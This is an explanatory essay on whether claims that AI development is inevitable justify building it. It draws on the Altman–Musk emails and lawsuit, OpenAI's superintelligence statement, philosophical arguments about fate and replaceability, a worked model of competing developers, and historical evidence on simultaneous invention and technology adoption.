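# The "ship has already sailed" argument in AI strategy: when claims of inevitability are justified and when they make themselves true

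## What does the "ship has already sailed" argument claim?

The "ship has already sailed" argument, common in debates over artificial intelligence (AI), starts from an inevitability claim and ends with advice to a particular company, government or person. An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology will be developed or spread whatever a given actor, or any actor, does. AI developers have given such claims as a reason to build systems they consider dangerous, and opponents of a pause have given them as a reason to carry on. Some inevitability claims are true. Others are false when first made, and a few of those come true because enough people act on them.

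### An email of May 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought they could get many of the top fifty or so people to work on it. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit, the staff would earn start-up-like pay if it worked, and the project would comply with all regulation and aggressively support it. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, in the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reprinted the exchange from the record of a later lawsuit.

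Google was the company to beat because in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, one of the most advanced AI laboratories. In the *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025), Musk's lawyers allege that he tried and failed to stop the sale. They quote Altman's email as an exhibit but leave out the word "anyway", which appears in both the newsletter's text and a second reprint, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

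In June Musk agreed to a more detailed plan, and in December 2015 the founders announced OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT. Musk put in $38 million in its first years, then fell out with the others and sued them for turning a charity into a business. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), the jury found in May 2026 that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Because the verdict was based on the filing date, the complaint's claim that Altman feigned altruism to win Musk's money remains an allegation.

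Altman already considered AI dangerous when he proposed building general AI himself. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from three months earlier, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The inevitability claim reconciles those two positions, which is a large part of its appeal to people who worry about the technology they work on.

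### The argument as premises

Written out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The technology will come whatever this actor does.
2. So this actor's restraint prevents nothing.
3. Taking part brings influence or gain.
4. So the actor should take part, or at least should not oppose the technology.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about influence or gain, which people often leave unstated. If restraint prevents nothing, an actor who wanted to prevent the technology has one less reason to hold back, but still needs a reason to build, such as profit, a say over safety rules, or the chance to get there before a worse builder. The milder conclusion, that the actor should not oppose the technology, also needs the premise that opposition has some downside, because a futile protest with no downside is no worse than silence.

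Altman at least partly stated the missing premise when he said it would be better for someone other than Google to build AI. He did not argue that a new laboratory would overtake Google rather than only compete with it.

Other versions of the argument leave more unstated. Fortune (2023) quoted a man who had declined to sign a petition to stop work on AI because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". His reason supports refusing only if the world is better off with both countries building AI than with China building it alone, or if signing would have slowed America down and done some harm. Either premise may be true, but he gives no argument for them in the quotation.

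OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) gives a fuller version of the argument. In it, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever gave two reasons for building superintelligence, by which they meant systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across the full range of mental tasks. They expected superintelligence to lead to a much better world. They also thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop, because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of builders is growing fast, and a halt would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work either. They concluded, "So we have to get it right".

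These two reasons are in tension. If superintelligence will come regardless of what OpenAI does, then so will most of its benefits, and OpenAI cannot count them as a reason to take part. It would need evidence that the technology turns out better with OpenAI among the builders. The closing "we" obscures this. If it means humanity, the sentence is reasonable but gives OpenAI in particular no reason to build. If it means the company, the argument depends on the premise that OpenAI's involvement improves the outcome, and the passage contains no support for that premise.

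### Three claims behind one phrase

"That ship has sailed" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

Taken literally, the phrase is a claim about the past, that something already exists and nobody can recall it. The clearest example in AI is a model with open weights. Weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and once a developer has published them, anyone can copy the files and run the model. The developer cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. But the fact that one model cannot be recalled has no bearing on whether anybody should train a more capable one next year.

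Altman's email of May 2015 forecasts that someone will build the technology. The ship had not yet sailed, since OpenAI did not exist and Altman had reported in his blog post that most people in the field felt superhuman machine intelligence was still many years off. A forecast of this sort needs its own kind of support, such as evidence that there are many capable builders with strong incentives and no practical way to police them all. OpenAI's founders tried to supply that support in their 2023 list, and the AI start-up Mechanize has since defended a more general version of the argument in an essay.

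The phrase can also mean only that a particular actor cannot change the outcome. That is a much weaker claim, because actors who cannot change the outcome individually may still be able to change it together. If either America or China stopped alone, the other would carry on, but the two could still stop by agreement. The man in Fortune moved between these claims within a couple of sentences. He said he did not think "we can stop the progress", which is a claim about everyone, and then supported his refusal to sign with a point about what happens when one country stops. That point is a fair objection to a unilateral halt, but not to a joint one unless he also thinks a joint halt can't be achieved.

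### Whether, when, in what form, by whom

Even a true claim of inevitability may settle less than it seems to. At least four things about a technology can be settled or open, and OpenAI's early history has an example of each.

- Whether anyone develops it at all. Altman treated this as closed. In his blog post he had already found it extremely hard to believe that superhuman machine intelligence was not very likely to arrive at some point.
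- When it arrives. Here the same post is openly uncertain: Altman thought it difficult to hold strong opinions about whether the technology was ten or a hundred years away. For anyone trying to make it safe, the difference between those dates is enormous.
- In what form. Musk testified in April 2026, as Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026), in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, reported, that he had wanted "an open source nonprofit as opposed to a closed source for-profit". The safeguards that developers build in belong here as well.
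- By whom. Google or someone else was the original question, and it soon came up again inside OpenAI. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", the very outcome that they had founded the company to prevent.

An answer to one of these does not settle the others. Altman's proposal depended on that, because founding a laboratory to beat Google makes sense only if who will build the technology is still undecided, even if its arrival is not. OpenAI's founders reasoned the same way in 2023, when they called superintelligence very hard to stop but still suggested an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. They also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability at the frontier, which would be useless if the date of arrival were already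 fixed.

The argument is therefore weakest in the step from "the technology will come" to "restraint prevents nothing". That step holds only if the actor cares just about whether the technology arrives, not when it arrives or who builds it. Even if arrival is certain, a laboratory that holds back may delay a system by a year, or leave its development to others who are more careful or less careful.

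Joining the AI race may also speed it up. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that the founding of OpenAI, and the later split that produced its rival Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow. He is a poor witness on this point because he owns a competing AI company and had lost his case against OpenAI two months earlier. Still, what he describes is possible, and the 2015 email contains nothing about timing.

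### Four terms

The argument concerns an action's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if an actor does something and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, to use an invented number, that without OpenAI another company would have released a comparable chatbot two years later. Founding OpenAI would then have had no effect on whether such chatbots exist, but it would have made them appear two years earlier.

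Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does. Few inevitability claims about AI are fatalist in this strict sense. When the OpenAI founders pointed to falling costs and a growing number of builders, they were describing human choices, and the technology would not arrive if all those builders stopped. "Anyway" in Altman's email is best read as "because others will do it".

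Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds it almost everywhere in American public life, although most scholars of the subject now hold that societies shape their technologies. Its main example is an October 2025 video lecture in which Senator Bernie Sanders presents AI as a force that acts on Americans from outside. The criticism is only half fair, because Sanders takes the coming transformation as given but argues in the same lecture that who gains and who loses is still open, and so calls for a 32-hour week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy.

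A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it, and would otherwise have been false. The belief that Google had an unbeatable lead could have become one. Altman testified in May 2026 that he almost did not start OpenAI because he thought Google was so far ahead (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). If he and every other possible founder had been deterred, nobody would have challenged Google, and the belief would have helped to make its lead unbeatable.

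### What people use the argument for

The argument matters because people with money and authority use it to make decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's founders gave it as one of their two reasons for building AI at all. Altman also made the argument to Musk when he began seeking his support. Musk eventually gave tens of millions of dollars, though he had his own quarrel with Google and might have given the money without it.

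People also use the argument to justify racing, and the belief that a rival will build the technology can be enough, whether or not the rival is trying. Technology and Society describes the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, which warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb had become possible and pointedly noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany's supposed progress made the project seem necessary, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Even without the letter, others might have built an atomic bomb later.

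The last common use of the argument is to oppose regulation, on the ground that rules at home only move the work abroad. Senators and witnesses have raised the same worry in US Senate hearings on AI. Altman himself once rejected this reasoning. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates to the first week of March 2015, he urged every government to regulate superhuman machine intelligence. He considered the objection that this would hand the technology to another country, and answered that a little regulation was unlikely to outweigh American companies' head start and density of talent.

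According to Musk's complaint, Altman was at that time recruiting him to help with an open letter asking the US government for such rules. By 24 June, in the message that Internal Tech Emails reprints in *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman was suggesting that they hold the letter back until the new laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Altman planned to release the letter then, with a message saying that, now that the work had begun, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needs for safety. He also suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out. He now meant to start building first, but he had not given up on regulation, as the proposals of 2023 show.

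## If it will happen anyway, does it matter what one actor does?

Greek philosophers gave the name "Idle Argument" to the leap from "it will happen anyway" to "there is no point in acting", because anyone who accepted it would do nothing in life. Cicero illustrates it in *De Fato* (44 BC, trans. H. Rackham, 1942) with a sick man. Whether or not he calls a doctor, he will recover if he is fated to and won't if he is fated not to. One or the other is fated, so on this argument calling a doctor is pointless.

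Cicero adds that the argument doesn't need the word "fate". The reasoning is the same if the premise is "it has always been true that he will recover". So a forecaster who doesn't believe in fate, and only thinks it is true that AI will arrive, can make the same mistake.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held that everything happens by fate, so he needed an answer. He separated simple facts from complex ones. His example of a simple fact is that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does before then. A complex fact depends on another event. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it can't be true that he will have him "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", and Milo can't wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. The man's recovery may likewise be fated together with his calling the doctor (Rackham's word for such pairs is "condestinate"), in which case he recovers because he called.

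The first premise is faulty because "he will recover" does not imply "he will recover whatever he does". A man with a cold and a man with an infected wound may both recover, but only the man with the cold can safely skip the doctor.

By Cicero's account, Carneades, a later head of the Academy in Athens, rejected Chrysippus's paired facts. He argued that if everything has earlier causes, everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had shown that calling the doctor does some good, but not that the man was free not to call. Scholars still argue over this. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends one ancient version of the Idle Argument as effective against the Stoics, while granting that many of Alexander's other arguments fail. To decide whether to build AI,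 a company needs to know whether its choice changes anything, not whether the choice is free, and Chrysippus was right about the first question.

Chrysippus's reply doesn't address replaceability, though, which is the degree to which others would do an actor's work if that actor stopped. If there are five competent doctors in the sick man's house, his recovery still depends on treatment, but not on any particular doctor. Each could truthfully say that he will recover whether or not she treats him. Altman's "anyway" also relied on replaceability.

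### Working for what is bound to come

Marxists faced a political version of the same puzzle, since many of them thought socialism was inevitable and still spent their lives fighting for it. John Molyneux, a Marxist writer, asks why anyone needs to fight for socialism if Marx proved that it is coming.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen took this up in his essay *Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency* (1988). He had already given the core of an answer in a footnote to his book on Marx's theory of history, which Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) quotes. Cohen wrote that if the revolution is inevitable, it is because of what rational people are bound to do, not in spite of them. This is Chrysippus's answer with workers in place of the doctor. On Cohen's account, capitalism gives enough people a good reason to overthrow it, and they act because they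 see that reason.

The socialist publication Left Voice quotes nearly the same sentence and calls Cohen's view technological determinism, or more precisely fatalism. Calling it determinism is partly justified, since he saw the growth of productive forces as driving history. But calling it fatalism is wrong, because in his account the revolution does not happen unless workers take part.

A better objection is that people are not reliably rational. Jacobin replies that the same objection would also discredit the supply and demand curves in an economics textbook. That reply works if Cohen's claim is only about tendencies. But Cohen's argument requires inevitability, and an economist who expects most buyers to respond to a price rise does not usually call the result inevitable.

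His answer explains why a class would act, but not why an individual worker would. If millions of others are bound to fight, she can stay at home and still get socialism.

One answer is that an actor can affect when the inevitable happens. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that a society cannot skip the stages of its development but can shorten and lessen the birth-pangs. Cohen later gave a lecture on this picture of revolution as childbirth, the "obstetric motif" in the subtitle of Gifford Lectures' *Hegel in Marx*. The Mises Institute, a libertarian body with no sympathy for Marxism, also gives timing as a reason to help bring about the inevitable, since action can make the change come sooner. The strength of this reason for one worker depends on how much sooner the change comes because of her, which may be only minutes.

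*Fate and Will in the Marxian Vision* (2007) gives a less flattering explanation. People who already sympathise with revolution are drawn to determinism because it rationalises impulses they would have acted on anyway, much as believers in predestination have worked hard for a salvation already settled. If so, their belief in inevitability was never their reason for acting. An engineer who badly wants to build AI could likewise be drawn to the claim that "it's coming anyway". That would be a reason to check the claim carefully, but it would not make the claim false.

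In *Inevitability in History* (1971), the philosopher Monroe Beardsley defines one event as making another inevitable when the people who wanted to prevent the second had no power to do so. The definition covers only opponents, so a revolution can be inevitable even though its supporters could have called it off.

A developer worried about AI helps bring the technology about as long as it keeps building it. If it stops, it joins the people who would rather the technology did not come, and gives them another capable member. Whether AI is inevitable in Beardsley's sense can therefore depend on which side such developers choose.

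Cohen eventually stopped believing that socialism was inevitable. In his later view, as the London Review of Books' *Self-Ownership, Freedom and Equality* describes it, socialism is a moral ideal that will be realised, if at all, only when enough people believe in it for its own sake. Somebody therefore had to argue that it was worth having.

### "Someone else would do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined replaceability at length in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that the same reasoning would also apply to working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber at Belsen, since somebody is always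 willing to do those jobs.

Glover still takes the excuse seriously, because he judges acts by their consequences. If the scientist's choice really makes no difference, Glover has no grounds for calling it wrong. So he asks when it is true that one person's choice makes no difference.

Some arguments that one actor makes no difference rest on mistaking a small effect for no effect. Glover separates outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as an election, from outcomes that come in degrees. A vote that does not decide an election does not change who wins. But someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may keep the whole community without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer, which is a loss even though nobody notices it.

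Glover uses a story about bandits to show that unnoticed losses count. A hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each eats a different villager's lunch. The next week they have moral doubts, until one points out that each bowl holds a hundred beans and nobody would miss a single bean. So each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, though no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, a rule he calls the principle of divisibility.

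A given AI system will either be built eventually or never be built, but how soon it arrives is a matter of degree.

When the replacement is perfect, so that even the date stays the same, people often reply, "What if everyone did that?" Glover doesn't think this helps. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of the act has to include the relevant circumstances. The question then becomes what would happen if every biologist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is still that nothing would change.

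Glover puts more weight on side effects. The scientist who refuses can look for useful research, whereas his replacement probably wasn't choosing work by its social benefit and might have done nothing useful otherwise. A refusal on principle may also lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some effects also reinforce themselves. When a small party loses votes, more of its supporters conclude that it can't win and desert it, a process Glover calls a spiral. If refusals work this way, an early one may have more effect than it seems to.

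He thinks these effects normally give very good reasons to turn the weapons job down, even when somebody else is certain to take it. But he doesn't claim that they always do. A scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family and no other job prospects, might do better to accept.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, questions how Glover treats fairness. He accepts that a man who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, because they have to push harder, but he doesn't think a voter wrongs anyone by staying at home while his party wins. Someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to leave the work to others even when this doesn't add to their work. On that view, a developer that relies on its rivals' restraint can be faulted even if its own contribution is too small to matter.

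Bernard Williams objected to deciding such questions by adding up consequences. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) he described George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague answers that the work will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously. Judged by consequences alone, George should plainly accept, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that it was also wrong to find the question so easy. He argued that each person has a special responsibility for what he does, as opposed to what other people do, and that a man loses his integrity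 if he must drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans change which act has the best consequences.

Glover replied to the argument from integrity with another of Williams's cases, in which a traveller can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, whom soldiers will otherwise kill along with the rest. Williams said only that it was not obvious the traveller should shoot. Glover thought that refusing would put the traveller's own moral purity ahead of other people's lives. He says we can admire the character of someone who could not bring himself to shoot and still think he chose wrongly. Williams and Glover agree about the facts of these cases but disagree about whether it matters in itself that a bad result comes from one's own action, and evidence about replaceability cannot settle that.

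In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so that it would exclude bystanders.

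He still thought people should consider whether someone would replace them. In another of his cases, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. One of the four could leave and save ten other people on her own, and a fifth person would then take her place on the platform. She should leave, because the miners will be saved either way. If she instead credits herself with saving a quarter of the miners, she will stay and the ten will die.

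Companies that are all building the same dangerous thing at once resemble the two gunmen. If what they do together is wrong, none of them is excused by what the others do. It is unclear whether the chemist and his rival form a set in Parfit's sense, because the rival is only waiting for the job and has not done anything yet. Parfit's principle also gives limited help to someone deciding alone. A gunman who lowers his weapon while the other fires saves nobody, so the two would have to agree not to shoot.

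"Someone else would do it" is sometimes correct about the consequences of an act, but it usually doesn't excuse the person who does it. For example, a court can convict a getaway driver even if another driver was available.

### Five developers

Glover's scientist and George both know what will happen if they refuse. Companies seldom do, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Five developers are trying to build the same system. Each has a constant 10% a year success rate, independent of the others, and none gives up. Their combined rate is 50% a year, and the average wait is one divided by that rate, so the first success comes after two years on average.

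If one developer leaves, the combined rate falls to 40% a year and the average wait grows to 2.5 years. Success is still certain eventually, so "it will happen anyway" is true in both cases, but leaving delays it by six months on average.

That assumes the other four carry on as before. They might instead speed up by hiring the leaver's engineers and winning over its investors, or slow down because they have one fewer rival.

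| What happens | Combined yearly rate | Average wait | Chance of success within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five continue | 50% | 2 years | 92% |
| One leaves, the rest carry on as before | 40% | 2.5 years | 86% |
| One leaves, the rest speed up by 25% | 50% | 2 years | 92% |
| One leaves, the rest slow down by 10% | 36% | about 2.8 years | 83% |

If the other four developers speed up by 25%, the delay disappears. If they speed up by more than that, leaving backfires and the technology arrives sooner. At 30%, the average wait falls to about 1.9 years. If they instead slow down by 10%, leaving delays the technology by more than nine months rather than six. Leaving can therefore be useless, harmful or well worth doing, depending on how the other four respond, and their responses depend on what each believes about the rest.

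The effect of one developer leaving also depends on how many there are. With two, a departure would double the average wait from five years to ten, unless the remaining developer doubled its pace. With twenty, it would add about ten days to an average wait of six months. "We are only one of many" is therefore a better argument when there are many developers than when there are few, even though the technology is equally certain to arrive in both cases.

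The last column matters if, for example, governments will have a treaty ready in five years, or researchers will have a reliable safeguard. If all five developers continue, there is an 8% chance that the system will not have arrived by then. If one leaves and the rest carry on as before, the chance rises to nearly 14%. A sixth developer who joins because they think the technology is coming anyway lowers the chance and brings the average arrival forward by four months.

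These figures are not forecasts. Real developers learn as they go and copy each other, so their chances are neither constant nor independent. A company that had been publishing its methods might slow its rivals just by no longer publishing them.

### When a careful actor leaves

Defenders of taking part can accept all of this and still argue that the developer should stay, because a six-month delay may be worth little. If nobody uses the time to make the system safer or write better rules, the same thing happens half a year later, and the people the technology would have helped have waited for nothing.

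They can also say that who builds the technology matters more than when. Suppose two of the five developers are careful and three are careless. The chance that a careful one builds it first is 40%. If one of the careful two leaves and the rest carry on as before, that chance falls to 25%. If a careless newcomer takes its place, the chance falls to 20% and there is no delay. Anyone who thinks a careless developer's success would be a disaster could reasonably choose to stay. George's older colleague reasoned the same way, and so, in part, did the people who founded AI companies out of worry about AI.

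Glover considers something close to this plan. His scientist might take the weapons job and work as slowly as he can without getting fired, so that the research goes worse than it would under someone keener. Glover's objection is largely psychological. The scientist would have to deceive people continually, which is hard to confine to one part of his life, and if he despises what he does all day, he may lose the self-respect he needs to act morally. A careful AI company doesn't have to lie about its purpose, but it has to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Both will push it to be less careful, even though being careful was its reason for staying.

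Leaving can also change how the others behave. If the departure in the example persuades one of the three careless developers to become careful, two of the four remaining developers will be careful and the chance of a careful winner will rise to 50%.

George keeps the zealous man out by taking the job because there is only one post. AI development mostly lacks this constraint, since the number of developers isn't fixed at five. A careful company that enters the field shuts out a careless one only if it uses up something both need, such as scarce engineers, chips or money. In that case, staying in may hold a worse builder back. Otherwise, the careless company builds too, and the careful one has added its own 10% a year.

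## What would make the development of a technology inevitable?

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the fullest recent case that technology follows a fixed course. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor.

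In the essay, which ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, they consider whether their own company, Mechanize, should build AI agents that do entire jobs or tools that help people do them. They think the agents will be built regardless, because they are so much more useful than tools, and that Mechanize can only speed up their development or leave the work to others.

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. They call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made at about the same time and technologies that isolated civilisations developed independently. They then argue that if a technology brings quick, overwhelming economic or military gains and has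 no substitute, nobody can refuse it for long. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, because AI that could do any job would bring such gains. In their view, tools that only assist workers are no substitute, because a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

They treat two of the four questions as closed, namely whether full automation will happen and what form it will take. They leave the date open, since they concede that bans can delay automation and they want readers to help speed it up. Unlike many people who say "it's coming anyway", they also give a reason for taking part. They expect full automation to bring medical cures for billions of people now alive, so delay would do harm. A reader can accept either that reason or the claim of inevitability without accepting the other.

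### When several people invent the same thing

Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist, and they support this with cases in which two people developed similar inventions at nearly the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium with electricity, without knowing of each other's work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for nearly the same telephone.

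The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) had made that argument a century earlier in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901, as Kelly (2010) recounts in *What Technology Wants*. The steamboat had five claimants and the electric railway at least six. They suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They claimed inevitability only for inventions whose preconditions are in place. Such inventions don't depend on any single inventor, but nobody can know in advance what they will be.

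Robert K. Merton argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of those would have had several discoverers if the first publication had not led others to drop their work. If he was right, even a complete count of multiple discoveries would understate how replaceable scientists are.

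Even when several people independently invent the same technology, who ends up with it is still open. The patent office recorded Bell's telephone application as its fifth filing of the day and Gray's as its thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's design, then fought Bell's company in a dispute that cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879, as Brian Potter describes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

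The bigger problem is that a list of duplicates can't show how common duplicates are. It leaves out inventions that only one person made, as well as possible inventions that nobody made, which left no record to count. Suppose each possible invention has two inventors on average, and chance alone decides how many each one gets (a Poisson distribution). About 69% of the inventions that exist would then have more than one inventor, which Ogburn and Thomas would have taken as strong support for inevitability. But nearly 14% of possible inventions would never be made.

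Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to cover whole fields, not just famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but Clancy puts the chance of being beaten on any one project at about 2.5%. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they make in one database, and about 2.9% of the proteins there involved more than one independent discovery. For American patents the rate was about 0.02%, based on 1,329 disputes the patent office decided over who had invented something first and some 6.3 million successful applications from a similar period.

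Clancy uses such rates to estimate how often someone else would eventually make a missed discovery. If the chance is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, the chance that nobody has made it falls to 12%. He thinks a rate near 10% is plausible for important ideas because more people look for them. For example, the protein cluster that drew the most submissions had almost fifty times as many as the median one. He concludes that the "main trunk" of knowledge is fairly robust but the branches and twigs are not. The most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody sees until after they are discovered.

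The Cold War was closer to an experiment, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked for decades with limited contact. When the barrier fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. He had already asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had worked a lot on such problems. Clancy notes, however, that the new results had no obvious large effect on the quality of mathematics overall. Perhaps the most important ideas had already spread between the two sides, or each side had found them independently.

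Simultaneous invention is therefore good evidence that one person dropping out probably won't prevent a technology for long if many others can see that it would be valuable and roughly how to get it. It doesn't show that all technologies arrive in a set order, or that the arrival date is fixed. Barnett and colleagues note that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But GPT-4 also depended on Google having published the design such models use, and on wealthy donors having funded OpenAI without expecting a return. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago counts both as choices that brought AI forward, possibly by decades.

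### The wheel in Mexico

Barnett and colleagues infer from the similarities between Aztec and Spanish civilisation that problems often have only one efficient solution. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the two civilisations had developed separately for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, money, stone monuments and a hereditary nobility.

Luke Drago, whose company builds AI meant to help individual people stay in work, uses the wheel as a counterexample to claims of inevitability. Mesoamerican children had wheeled toys, and the Maya built raised, paved roads, including one over sixty miles long, but nobody there used wheels to move goods. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago thinks this is inadequate because people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows themselves, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto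 the animals' backs.

This example is awkward for the Mechanize founders, who list the wheel among the things that distant civilisations developed independently. It is less of a problem for their argument about large advantages. People in Mesoamerica invented the wheel but did not use it for transport. If a handcart on those roads was only slightly better than a porter, the wheel offered no large advantage and people could do without it.

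The comparison with Spain is also weaker than it looks because Spain didn't develop everything on the list by itself. For example, it got zero from India through the Arab world. The number of independent cases is therefore closer to two, one for each landmass, than to the number of civilisations.

Maas, in *No True Scotland*, questions how people choose which societies to count as civilisations. If a "civilisation" means a society with monumental buildings, roads and a standing army, then every civilisation has them by definition. Cahokia, in North America, had a complex and powerful hierarchical society without writing. Stone buildings also look more universal than they were, partly because wooden ones have not survived. In the second century, for example, the Kushans built wooden towers at least 400 feet high at what is now Peshawar, and lightning eventually burned them down.

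Defenders of inevitability can answer that ancient societies are poor guides because modern capitalism makes technological development much more regular. Maas finds this the most interesting reply, but points out that historians still disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. Candidates include cheap coal, the printing press and a "culture of improvement", and each would make different earlier technologies relevant. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the older evidence, but it doesn't show that capitalism has no such effect today.

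### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe called his proposed mechanism for that effect military–economic adaptationism. Some technologies make a society richer or stronger. Societies that adopt them gain on those that don't, and the laggards have to copy them, lose influence or risk conquest. This can happen even if nobody wants the overall result. A king who dislikes railways may still build them because his neighbour has them and his successors may lose territory if he refuses.

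The mechanism works only where competition is strong, the technology affects who wins, and the losers have enough time to copy the winners or disappear. Dafoe also stressed that the scale of analysis matters. A historian who follows one design for ten years will see engineers, customers and officials making real choices, and can be right about that period. Someone who compares many societies over several centuries can also be right that those choices largely cancel out while the technologies that bring power keep spreading.

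In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread more evenly among states, on the theory that each government then has more reason to fear the others. Their data cover twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured the yearly growth in units per head for each technology in each country, which gave them more than 80,000 observations. They calculated the concentration of power from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use.

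Milner and Solstad found that adoption was faster when power was less concentrated. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, adoption grew by 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, about 31% faster. This effect was larger than those they found for war, civil war or regime change. Shifts in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but changes in adoption did not help to predict later shifts in concentration. When they excluded televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy, the link was about 20% stronger, as would be expected if governments act out of fear of one another.

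Their example of this is Sweden. By 1853 its parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than twenty-five years, and private attempts had failed. One objection was that trains might spread cholera. When the Crimean War broke out, members began to worry about Sweden's security. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw railway financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to large public investment. In the early 1870s the government spent almost 15% of its revenue on building railways. Their military value was already well known, but the war made the danger feel more urgent.

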